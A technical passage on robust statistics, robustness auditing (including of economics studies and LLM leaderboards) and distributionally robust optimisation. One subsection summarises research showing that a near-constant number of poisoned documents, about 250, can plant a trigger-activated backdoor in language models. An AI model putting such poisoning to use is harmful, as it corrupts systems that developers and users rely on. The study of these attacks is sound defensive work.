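Each coordinate's median is off by 0.066, the largest bias that 5% contamination can cause in one dimension. But the errors all have the same sign, and across 400 coordinates they combine to 0.066 × √400 = 1.32. All three errors grow like ε√d.

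John Tukey proposed a median that avoids this growth. It is a point close to the median of the data along every direction, including diagonal ones, and its error is of order ε in any number of dimensions. No estimator can beat order ε, because two normal distributions whose means differ by about ε can look identical after contamination. However, computing Tukey's median is NP-hard in general, and the simplest method with the same accuracy checks a number of directions that grows exponentially with d.

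### Filtering

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension d. Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala independently found an efficient method whose error grows only as √log d.

The filtering algorithm uses the fact that outliers cannot move the mean without also raising the variance. Suppose the outliers move the sample mean by t in some direction. Since they make up only a share ε of the sample, they must lie about t/ε away from the mean in that direction on average, which adds about ε(t/ε)² = t²/ε to the variance. With ε = 0.05, moving the mean by 1 adds about 20 to a variance that should be 1. The algorithm therefore repeats three steps:

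1. Compute the sample covariance matrix and find the direction v with the largest variance, which is the matrix's top eigenvector.
2. If this variance is not much above 1, return the sample mean.
3. Otherwise, delete or down-weight the points that lie far from the mean along v, and go back to step 1.

In the example, the variance is 19.95 along the diagonal and 0.95 in every direction perpendicular to it. The outliers all lie at 20 along the diagonal, while clean points rarely lie beyond 4, so one round removes every outlier.

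A more careful adversary spreads the outliers so that they overlap with clean points in every direction. The filter then has to delete some clean points too, but it still makes progress if it deletes more outliers than clean points. One rule takes the εn points farthest from the mean along v and deletes each with probability proportional to its squared distance. If the variance along v is high enough, outliers contribute at least half of the sum of these squared distances, so on average the rule deletes at least as many outliers as clean points. It always deletes the farthest point, so the algorithm eventually stops. A deterministic version reduces the points' weights in the same proportions.

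Some outliers may remain when the filter stops, but they can move the mean only slightly. The adversary can partly offset the variance they add by removing extreme clean points. With ε = 0.05, removing the most extreme 5% of the clean points along a direction lowers their variance to 0.76. Outliers can then move the mean by at most 0.12 without raising the total variance above 1. Removing clean points from one side can move the mean by a further 0.11. A sample with variance at most 1 in every direction therefore has a mean within 0.23 of μ, whatever the dimension. The filter stops at a somewhat higher variance, which increases this bound by a constant factor. The argument needs a sample of order d/ε², or about 160,000 examples here if the constant is 1.

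The best possible error depends on what one assumes about the clean data. In the table, all constants are 1 and ε = 0.05.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the best error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 in every direction | ε | 0.05 |
| Variance 1, tails no heavier than normal | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.087 |
| Variance 1, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 |
| Variance at most 1 | √ε | 0.22 |

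Efficient algorithms achieve the last three rates, up to constants. For normal data, Diakonikolas and Kane describe a more elaborate filter that achieves order ε if the adversary only adds points. If the adversary can also remove points, no fast algorithm in the broad class that uses the data only through estimated averages can improve on ε√log(1/ε).

The first version of the algorithm was impractical because a direct implementation often removed no outliers, according to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, a 2017 follow-up. The follow-up reduced the required sample size and adjusted the steps, after which the method worked in hundreds of dimensions. In a test on genetic data, the revised method recovered a map of Europe that outliers had obscured.

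Filtering can also protect predictors during training. The gradient of the risk is the mean of the gradients on individual examples, so a training method can use a robust estimate of this mean instead of the ordinary average.

### Resilience

In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) identified a simple property of the clean data that makes robust estimation possible. A set of points is (σ, ε)-resilient around μ if the mean of the remaining points is within σ of μ whenever at most a share ε of the points is deleted.

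Suppose a corrupted sample of n points contains a clean set S of (1 − ε)n points that is resilient around μ, meaning that deleting any share of S up to ε/(1 − ε) leaves a mean within σ of μ. The estimator finds a set S′ of the same size that is equally resilient around some centre, and returns that centre. S and S′ each leave out only εn points, so they share at least (1 − 2ε)n points. Deleting at most a share ε/(1 − ε) of either set therefore leaves their overlap. By resilience, the mean of the overlap is within σ of both μ and the centre of S′, so the estimator's error is at most 2σ.

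For normal data with ε = 0.05, the share ε/(1 − ε) is 5.3%. Deleting that share from one end moves the mean by 0.113, so the error is at most about 0.23 in large samples, in any number of dimensions. If we know only that the clean data have variance at most V in every direction, deleting a share ε moves their mean by at most √(Vε/(1 − ε)), which gives the √ε rate in the table.

Resilience is a property of the data, whereas the earlier notions of stability are properties of the algorithm. If deleting a small share of the good points has little effect on their mean, some estimator can approximate that mean even after bad points are added. The estimator can't be the ordinary mean of the corrupted sample, which can be arbitrarily wrong.

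Resilience is useful even when most of the data are bad. If only a share α below ½ is clean, the adversary can add shifted copies of the clean data, and nobody can tell which copy is genuine. Steinhardt and colleagues show that if the clean data are resilient enough, one can still produce a list of at most 2/α candidates, at least one of them close to μ.

Searching all subsets for a resilient one takes exponential time, so an efficient algorithm needs a condition that is easier to check, such as bounded variance. For Euclidean distance, Steinhardt and colleagues proved that if a set's mean is stable under deleting half of its points, then some subset containing at least half of the points has bounded variance in every direction. The bound does not depend on the dimension d.

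### Small errors in every example

*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) extends the idea to other estimates and other kinds of corruption. If two distributions are within ε in total variation, deleting a share ε from each can produce the same third distribution. If both are resilient, this deletion moves each mean by at most σ, so the two means are within 2σ of each other. The estimator can therefore replace the corrupted distribution with the nearest resilient one.

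For regression, the argument needs two conditions in place of a stable mean. The best predictor for the clean distribution must still do well after any deletion of a share ε, and any predictor that does well after such a deletion must also do well on the full distribution.

The same method covers corruption measured by the Wasserstein distance W₁, where every example may be slightly wrong. The mean moves by at most W₁, but the average of y² is harder to estimate. If 0.01% of the mass moves from 0 to 100, W₁ is only 0.01, but the average of y² rises by 1. Linear regression with squared loss has the same difficulty because it depends on averages of squares and products. Zhu and colleagues gave the first finite-sample guarantees for these problems, under conditions that limit the tails of the clean data.

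Because the total variation distance between a sample and a smooth distribution is always 1, Zhu and colleagues compare only the probabilities of selected events, such as all the points on one side of a plane. For these events, the difference between the sample and the distribution is of order √(d/n). *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) allows both kinds of corruption at once, arbitrary outliers and small shifts of the remaining points. (*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, from 2023, uses resilience in worst-case training, the subject of the next section.)

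### Auditing a finished analysis

Deleting each example in turn can miss the effect of deleting several together, but checking every group quickly becomes impractical. With 400 observations there are about a billion groups of four, so rerunning a one-second analysis without each group would take over 33 years.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, approximate the most influential group with influence functions. Give each observation a weight wᵢ, equal to 1 in the original analysis, and let ψᵢ be the derivative of the result with respect to wᵢ. This is the influence function at observation i, divided by n. Deleting a group D changes wᵢ from 1 to 0 for its members, so the result changes by approximately

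−Σ ψᵢ, summed over i in D.

To find the worst group of a given size, the analyst now only needs to sort the ψᵢ and take the most extreme ones. The analyst then repeats the analysis without these observations. If the conclusion changes, this proves that the result was sensitive, even if the approximation was poor.

For a mean, ψᵢ = (yᵢ − ȳ)/n. Suppose a million observations from a normal distribution have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero. But deleting the largest 1% of observations lowers the mean to −0.007. Deleting a random 1% would typically move it by 0.0001.

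More data do not reduce this sensitivity, because the worst-case change depends on the standard deviation itself, not on the standard error, which shrinks with √n. Broderick and colleagues therefore describe the sensitivity in terms of signal and noise. It can arise even when the model is correct and there are no outliers, if the effect is small relative to the spread of the influence scores.

### Results in published economics

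Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several prominent experiments. In Oregon, a lottery gave some low-income adults access to Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. In Mexico, one experiment studied cash transfers to poor households and their effects on neighbours who received nothing, and another studied access to small loans. The table gives the number of observations whose deletion was enough to change each conclusion. Standard errors are in brackets.

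| Result | Original estimate | To change significance | To reverse the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, reporting good health | 0.133 (0.026) | 162 (0.69%) | 275 (1.18%) |
| Medicaid, days not impaired by poor health | 1.32 (0.56) | 10 (0.05%) | 73 (0.33%) |
| Cash transfers, consumption of poor households | 33.9 (4.5) | 435 (4.14%) | 697 (6.63%) |
| Cash transfers, consumption of neighbours | 21.5 (9.4) | 3 (0.07%) | 30 (0.70%) |
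| Loans, household business profit | −4.5 (5.9) | 14 (0.08%) | 1 (0.01%) |

In the loan study of about 16,500 households, deleting one household changed the estimate from −4.5 to 0.4, and deleting 15 produced a statistically significant gain of 7.0. The original estimate was less than one standard error from zero, so its sign was already uncertain. The Medicaid results are more surprising because most had p-values well below 0.01, yet deleting less than 1% of the sample reversed the sign of all but one.

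The researchers in the cash transfer study had already removed the largest consumption values among the neighbours, but the result for that group was still fragile. The result for poor households was much more robust.

A sensitive result can still be correct, since the deleted observations may be accurate. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding such results and recommend treating them as less likely to apply to slightly different populations.

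### Rankings of language models

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used the same method on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a user sees answers from two language models and votes for the better one. The site gives each model i a score θᵢ, chosen to fit the votes to the formula

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

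The set of top k models changes only if a model inside it swaps places with one outside it. The audit therefore checks such pairs, starting with those whose scores are closest, and recomputes all the scores after deleting the most influential votes. This took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

| Leaderboard, with human votes | Deleted votes that change the top model | Share |
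|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the historical Chatbot Arena data, two versions of GPT-4 ranked first and second. In the two deleted votes, one of them had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting three votes was enough to change the top five. Rankings based on votes by language models were not consistently more or less robust than rankings based on votes by people.

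Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, and rankings are harder to reverse when the scores are further apart. The Chatbot Arena result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied, and does not suggest that two votes could move a weak model to the top.

### Failures of the approximation and later algorithms

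Influence functions can miss observations that are important only as a group. Suppose we fit a line y = θx to 100 points at x = 1, y = −1 and two points at x = 100, y = 100. The fitted slope is 0.990. Deleting either of the two distant points lowers it only to 0.980, because the remaining one still largely determines the slope. Deleting both lowers it to −1. The influence scores predict a total change of only 0.01, because the original line passes close to both points. An analyst who relies on this prediction instead of refitting without the two points will wrongly conclude that the slope is stable.

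Checking stability on one data set does not cover both deletions, because the sample left after the first deletion may be much less stable than the original. A uniform bound over all samples would cover both.

Broderick and colleagues also found that their approximation failed for a parameter measuring how much the effect of loans varied between countries. Variances cannot be negative, and a linear approximation does not account for this limit. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) looks for failures when very little ordinary data is deleted, whereas earlier work had found them in artificial examples or when deleting more than 1% of the data.

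The audit can miss an influential group, so proving that a result is robust requires a lower bound on the number of observations one would have to delete to change it. For a mean, the inequality behind resilience gives such a bound. Deleting 1% of the data moves the mean by at most 0.101 standard deviations, so it cannot change the sign of a mean that is further than that from zero.

Regression is harder, but several algorithms now address it. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022) gives provable methods for regressions with few variables. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) tests faster methods on published work in economics and political science. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) develops the approach further.

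### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Most guarantees for corrupted data are stated in terms of the share ε of bad examples. If the number of bad examples stays the same while the data set grows, ε tends to zero, and the damage may disappear too. It does for a regularised kernel method, by the bound in the previous section. With σ = κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, replacing 250 examples can change a prediction by at most 0.25 when n = 10,000 and by at most 0.0025 when n is a million.

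*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern for backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The number of malicious documents needed to create one was nearly constant across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, gives the number as 250. Smaller experiments by Souly and colleagues showed the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

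Suppose 250 documents raise the probability of the hidden behaviour on a triggered input by at least ½. If we replace the documents one at a time, at least one replacement must raise this probability by 0.002 or more. With a loss of 1 when the behaviour appears and 0 otherwise, the uniform stability constant γ is therefore at least 0.002. If the same 250 documents are enough at every size of data set, this lower bound does not fall as n grows. The experiments support that assumption only for the sizes and backdoors tested, and the largest model tested is small by current standards.

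Other kinds of damage do depend on the share of corrupted data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that poisoning a share ε of the data worsens a model's predictions of clean text by a relative amount of roughly Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and training time. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies text planted in public discussions to make models favour one answer over another. The effect was stronger at higher shares, and larger models retained less of it after training to follow instructions.

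The two patterns are compatible because they concern different inputs. A small corrupted share can have little effect on the average loss over ordinary text and still determine what the model does on a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains. The total variation bound on the risk does not cover such inputs, because they have almost no probability under P. Filtering may not help either, because it removes outliers that move an average, and a few hundred documents among millions may not move it. A guarantee against backdoors would have to specify how many bad examples it allows and hold on rare inputs as well as on average.

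## Worst-case risk over a ball of distributions

A training sample may contain no errors at all and still mislead, because future examples come from a different distribution. Suppose the sample comes from P and the predictor will face examples from Q. As the first section showed, the two risks of a predictor differ by at most L · W₁(P, Q) if its loss is L-Lipschitz, changing by at most L times the distance between examples. When the same L holds for every candidate in H, this also limits the cost of training on the wrong distribution. Let h_P be the best candidate under P, and let B_P and B_Q be the best achievable risks under the two distributions. Then

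R_Q(h_P) ≤ B_P + L · W₁(P, Q) ≤ B_Q + 2L · W₁(P, Q).

The smallest valid L differs between predictors. For a linear predictor w·x under absolute loss, moving the input by a distance t can change the loss by t times the length of w. Two predictors with similar training errors can therefore have very different guarantees. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) takes this into account by choosing the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk,

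min over h in H of [max of E_Q ℓ(h, z) over all Q with D(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ],

where P̂ is the empirical distribution of the training sample, D measures the difference between distributions, and ρ is the radius of the ball. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are available. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so later researchers turned to balls around the data, which can shrink as the sample grows.

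### Reweighting the data or moving it

The five observations 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the prediction 0.5 has an empirical risk of 0.04 under squared loss.

A divergence measures the distance from P̂ to Q by comparing the probabilities they give to each value. The Pearson χ²-divergence, for example, is the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new weights of the i-th observation. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to a value outside the sample, so every distribution in the ball is confined to the same n points. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, consider this restriction severe. In a Wasserstein ball, by contrast, mass can move to new values. The table shows the worst case for the prediction 0.5 in a χ² ball of radius 0.25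 and in a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed value (weight 0.2 each) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| New weights, χ² ball | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.0605 |
| New values, Wasserstein ball | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.0625 |

In the χ² ball, the worst distribution puts more weight on the observations with the largest losses. No reweighting can raise the risk above 0.09, the largest loss in the sample. In the Wasserstein ball, the worst distribution moves each observation 25% farther from the prediction, and the worst-case risk grows without limit as ρ increases.

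For a χ² ball of radius r, the worst-case risk is at most the empirical risk plus √r times the standard deviation of the losses, with equality as long as no weight has to become negative. Here the standard deviation is 0.041, so the bound is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.041. Kuhn and colleagues show that other smooth divergences have nearly the same effect when the radius is small. DRO with such a ball therefore resembles a penalty on the variability of the loss. Adding that penalty directly can make a convex problem NP-hard, but the worst case over a ball stays convex because it is a maximum of convex functions.

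A ball of reweighted distributions is suitable when next year's customers will be the same kinds of people in different proportions. If a new instrument will read slightly higher than the old one, the data values will change, so the ball that allows values to move is a better fit.

### The dual of the Wasserstein problem

The worst case is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, but duality reduces it to a minimum over a single number. Let moving mass from z to z′ cost d(z, z′)ᵖ per unit of mass, so that the ball allows a total cost of ρᵖ. Now charge a price u ≥ 0 for each unit of cost. For any Q in the ball, with z and z′ paired by the best coupling,

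E ℓ(h, z′) ≤ uρᵖ + E[ℓ(h, z′) − u d(z, z′)ᵖ]

≤ uρᵖ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z′ of [ℓ(h, z′) − u d(zᵢ, z′)ᵖ].

The last line contains a separate maximum for each observation and no longer involves Q. It is an upper bound for every u, so its smallest value over u is also an upper bound.

For positive ρ, this smallest value equals the worst-case risk. Mixing two transport plans mixes their transport costs and risks in the same proportions, so the worst-case risk is a concave function of the budget ρᵖ. It therefore lies on or below its tangent line at the given budget, and the slope of that line is the Lagrange multiplier for which the bound is exact.

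In the example, let m be the average of (yᵢ − a)² for a prediction a, and let the values move anywhere on the real line. With p = 2 and a price u above 1, the largest value of (y′ − a)² − u(y′ − y)² is (y − a)² · u/(u − 1). The dual problem is therefore to minimise uρ² + mu/(u − 1). The solution is u = 1 + √m/ρ, which gives

worst-case risk = (√m + ρ)².

For a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, the dual variable is 5 and the risk is (0.2 + 0.05)² = 0.0625. Since m is smallest when a is the mean, the mean remains the best prediction for every ρ. Here DRO raises the estimated risk by more than half without changing the prediction.

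A 1-Wasserstein ball would be useless for this loss because the worst-case risk over it is infinite. Moving a share s of the mass a distance ρ/s uses the whole budget ρ and adds about ρ²/s to the risk, which grows without bound as s shrinks to zero.

### Norm penalties for linear models

If the loss is L-Lipschitz and p = 1, setting the dual multiplier u to L makes the penalty for moving an example at least as large as the resulting increase in loss. The dual bound is then the empirical risk plus Lρ. Kuhn and colleagues show that this bound is exact if the loss is convex in the example, L is its smallest Lipschitz constant, and examples may lie anywhere in the space. Far from the data, a convex loss can keep rising at a rate close to L, so moving a tiny mass very far can raise the risk by almost Lρ while the distribution stays in the ball.

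For a linear predictor under absolute loss, with only the inputs allowed to move, L is ‖w‖ and DRO minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ |yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ρ‖w‖.

This is regularised ERM, with ρ in place of the regularisation parameter λ and the norm in place of its square. Suppose one predictor has a mean absolute error of 0.10 and a norm of 3, and another has an error of 0.12 and a norm of 1. ERM selects the first, but DRO selects the second for any ρ above 0.01. At ρ = 0.05, the worst-case risk is 0.25 for the first predictor and 0.17 for the second.

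The distance between inputs determines which norm of w appears. Euclidean distance gives the usual length of w. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, all the coordinates can move at once, and the norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the penalty used by the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero. Under squared loss with a 2-Wasserstein ball, moving an input by t changes the residual by at most t‖w‖, so the calculation for a single number gives (√m + ρ‖w‖)². The square-root lasso minimises this expression with the lasso's norm.

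Neural networks have no such formula, and even computing a Lipschitz constant can be NP-hard. One method fixes the penalty u instead of the radius. If u is large enough and the loss is smooth, finding the worst z′ near each training example is a concave maximization problem, which gradient ascent can solve. Adversarial training is the version that limits how far each example can move, whereas a Wasserstein ball with finite p limits an average of these distances.

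### Sensitivity to small shifts

For small radii, Bartl and colleagues found a formula that requires no optimisation over distributions. Let h* be the best predictor for the original distribution and R(h*) its risk. For p > 1, q = p/(p − 1) and a smooth loss, the lowest worst-case risk is

R(h*) + ρ · (E |∇_z ℓ(h*, z)|^q)^(1/q) + terms that are small compared with ρ,

where ∇_z is the gradient with respect to the example. (If several predictors are optimal at ρ = 0, the one with the smallest gradient term counts.) Moving an example a short distance t in its steepest direction adds t|∇_z ℓ| to its loss, and Hölder's inequality gives the best way to divide the budget among the examples. For p = 2, each example moves in proportion to its gradient, as in the table above.

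In the running example, the gradient is 2(y − 0.5), and its root mean square is 0.4. The estimate is 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.06, and the exact value is 0.0625. The difference is ρ², the kind of second-order term that *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) studies.

The formula contains only h*, so retraining against the worst case does not reduce the worst-case risk to first order. The formula is also useful for assessing a predictor that is already trained. Bartl and colleagues suggest using its gradient term to measure how vulnerable a neural network is to small malicious changes in its inputs.

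A second formula describes how the best predictor itself moves. For a parameter vector θ and p = 2, its derivative with respect to ρ at ρ = 0 is

−H⁻¹ E[∇_z∇_θ ℓ · ∇_z ℓ] / √(E |∇_z ℓ|²),

where H is the second derivative of the risk in θ. This plays the same role for small movements of the whole distribution as the influence function does for a small contamination. For the mean, ∇_z∇_θ ℓ is the constant −2 and the average of ∇_z ℓ is zero, so the derivative is zero. For a regression line y = wx whose inputs may move, the slope shrinks. If the fitted slope is 1, the root mean square residual is 0.2 and x² averages 1, the derivative is −0.2, and a radius of 0.05 reduces the slope to 0.99.

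### Choosing the radius

A natural choice is to make the ball large enough to contain P with probability at least 1 − δ. Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn developed this approach for Wasserstein balls. Whenever the ball contains P, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true risk of every predictor at once, including the trained one. If ĥ is the DRO predictor for a 1-Wasserstein ball, h* is the best candidate under P and L* is the Lipschitz constant of its loss, then

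R(ĥ) ≤ worst-case risk of ĥ ≤ worst-case risk of h* ≤ R(h*) + 2L*ρ.

Only the constant for h* matters here, whereas the bound for ERM at the start of this section needs a constant that covers every candidate.

The disadvantage is the size of the ball. For distributions with light tails in d dimensions and a large enough sample, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the radius as

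(log(c₁/δ)/(c₂n))^(1/max(d, 2)),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the tails and the dimension. With n = 10,000, the factor n^(−1/d) is 0.40 for d = 10 and 0.91 for d = 100, and halving the radius in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data. A better proof cannot remove this dependence. In d dimensions, n points leave gaps about n^(−1/d) wide, and mass has to travel across them to turn the sample into a smooth distribution.

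Later work avoided the problem by no longer requiring the ball to contain P, which is not necessary for an upper bound on the risk of the candidates in H. Suppose the losses of a fixed predictor have a standard deviation of 0.041 and the root mean square of their gradients is 0.4, as in the running example. By the normal approximation, the risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than 2.33 × 0.041/√n in only about 1% of samples. The DRO penalty is about 0.4ρ, so a radius of 0.24/√n covers this error regardless of the dimension. Kuhn and colleagues report several results that achieve the rate 1/√n for linear models, which depend on the input only through the one-dimensional quantity w·x. Rui Gao obtained similar guarantees for broader classes of losses by combining the gradient penalty with standard measures of the size of H.

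According to the survey, DRO behaves like ERM in large samples if ρ shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the penalty outweighs the sampling error if ρ shrinks more slowly.

A radius that tends to zero protects against an unlucky sample, but not against a real change in the distribution. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) makes this criticism of most existing bounds. The radius for a real shift has to come from knowledge about the future, because a sample from P carries no information about how far Q will be from P. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) warns that too large a radius can harm performance on unshifted data.

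Many analysts choose the radius ρ by cross-validation, which favors low held-out loss but does not ensure a valid bound. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) therefore tracks the cross-validated radius separately from the smallest radius whose worst-case risk exceeds the test risk in at least 95% of trials.

### Why reweighting can leave a classifier unchanged

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that divergence balls can fail to make classification more robust. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the worst reweighting moves weight from correct predictions to errors. For a given ball, the amount it can move depends only on the error rate e. In a χ² ball of radius 0.25, the worst-case error rate is e + 0.5√(e(1 − e)) until it reaches 1, which gives 0.25 for a classifier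 with e = 0.1 and 0.40 for one with e = 0.2. A classifier with a lower error rate never has a higher worst-case error rate, so DRO selects the same classifier as ERM.

In practice, people train with a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues showed that for a real-valued prediction, any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. Under mild conditions, minimizing the steeper loss still targets the best classifier for the training distribution, but is more sensitive to outliers. The conclusion is less negative for regression, where training and testing usually use the same loss, so a worst-case guarantee for that loss is meaningful.

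These theorems do not cover Wasserstein balls, where the worst case also depends on how close the examples lie to the boundary between classes. Hu and colleagues attributed the problem to balls that allow too many kinds of shift, and proposed adding assumptions about the structure of the shift. Suppose 5% of examples belong to a rare group. One classifier misclassifies 2% of the common examples and 60% of the rare ones, which is 4.9% overall. Another misclassifies 8% of each group. The first classifier has the lower worst-case error over any χ² ball for which that error is below 1. If only the proportions of the two groups can change, the second has the lower worst-case error, 8% instead of 60%.

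### Training for the worst group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea, called group DRO, on neural networks. Group DRO minimizes the highest risk over all mixtures of the groups. This is the risk of the worst group, because the risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks. During training, the method keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and uses these weights in the gradient steps. This takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training.

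The groups are defined by a label and a feature that usually, but not always, goes with it. Waterbirds contains 4,795 photographs of birds on artificial backgrounds, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. CelebA contains faces labelled by hair colour, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new examples from the worst group. In the rows for a strong penalty, the weight λ is at least a thousand times its usual value.

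| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. Both methods fitted nearly every training example, and a network with no training loss is optimal for the average and for the worst group alike. The failures came from a large generalisation gap in the rare groups. A strong penalty or early stopping reduces that gap but prevents a perfect fit, so some examples have to go wrong. ERM then sacrifices the rare group. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, its accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% even on the training data, compared with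 97.5% for group DRO. (A strong penalty did not help on MultiNLI.)

Small groups tend to have larger generalization gaps, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is its number of training examples and C is a constant to tune. In models trained with a strong ℓ2 penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

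A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. After a wider search over settings, this reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8% on the three data sets, while group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the DRO solution, but finding those weights means solving the DRO problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist.

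The advantage over simple balancing has not held up everywhere. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that subsampling or reweighting classes and groups matched the best methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. Group labels were more valuable for choosing between trained models than for training them. The more recent *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared group DRO with deep feature reweighting (DFR), another simple method, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data. Group DRO generally gave stronger corrections but needed more computation. The study also cautions that a few minority examples may not represent their group well enough, which limits any of these methods. Together, the experiments give stronger evidence that group information is useful than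 that the worst-case objective is the best way to use it.

### Preferences and reasoning in language models

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss falls as the model raises the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, relative to the same ratio under a fixed reference model. The people who supplied the preferences may differ from later users in region, language or culture.

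In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) minimised the worst-case DPO loss over a Wasserstein ball and over a ball in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) under Q. Both versions substantially improved alignment in their experiments when preferences shifted. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the worst case concentrates on pairs with a high loss, or on similar pairs that transport can reach. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that other researchers have applied the same construction to REBEL, another method of learning from preferences. *TPO* (2026) proposes a three-level distributionally robust DPO for data from outside the training distribution.

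Group DRO has also reached training for reasoning, where *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines it with reinforcement learning.

A pair with a reversed label also tends to have a high loss, so the worst-case distribution in a reweighting ball can give extra weight to pairs that training should ignore.

### Outliers

If someone enters 0.8 as 8 in the five observations from the start of this section, the mean rises from 0.5 to 1.94, while the median stays at 0.5. DRO with the χ² ball of radius 0.25 predicts 3.42, because the worst-case distribution doubles the weight on the wrong value to about 0.4. With a 2-Wasserstein ball, the best prediction is the mean, 1.94, so DRO adds no further error but doesn't correct the mean's.

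DRO therefore treats examples with high losses as signs of what future data may look like, while robust statistics treats them as possible errors. The two approaches can be combined by assuming that a small share of the sample is corrupted and that the clean part differs from the future distribution by a small movement of mass. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* does this with a ball defined by the Wasserstein distance after a share ε of the mass is discarded. With ε = 0.2, the value 8 can be discarded, so a distribution with 0.8 in its place lies inside the ball however far apart the two values are.

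Such a ball also contains distributions that put a share ε of their mass arbitrarily far away, so the squared loss over the ball has no upper limit. The method therefore considers only distributions that satisfy a tail condition, such as bounded variance or resilience. Kuhn and colleagues note that the method's guarantee depends on how sensitive the best predictor is, not on the size of H. For models that use the input only through k linear combinations, with k between 2 and d, the sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/k) instead of n^(−1/d).

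### The smallest harmful shift

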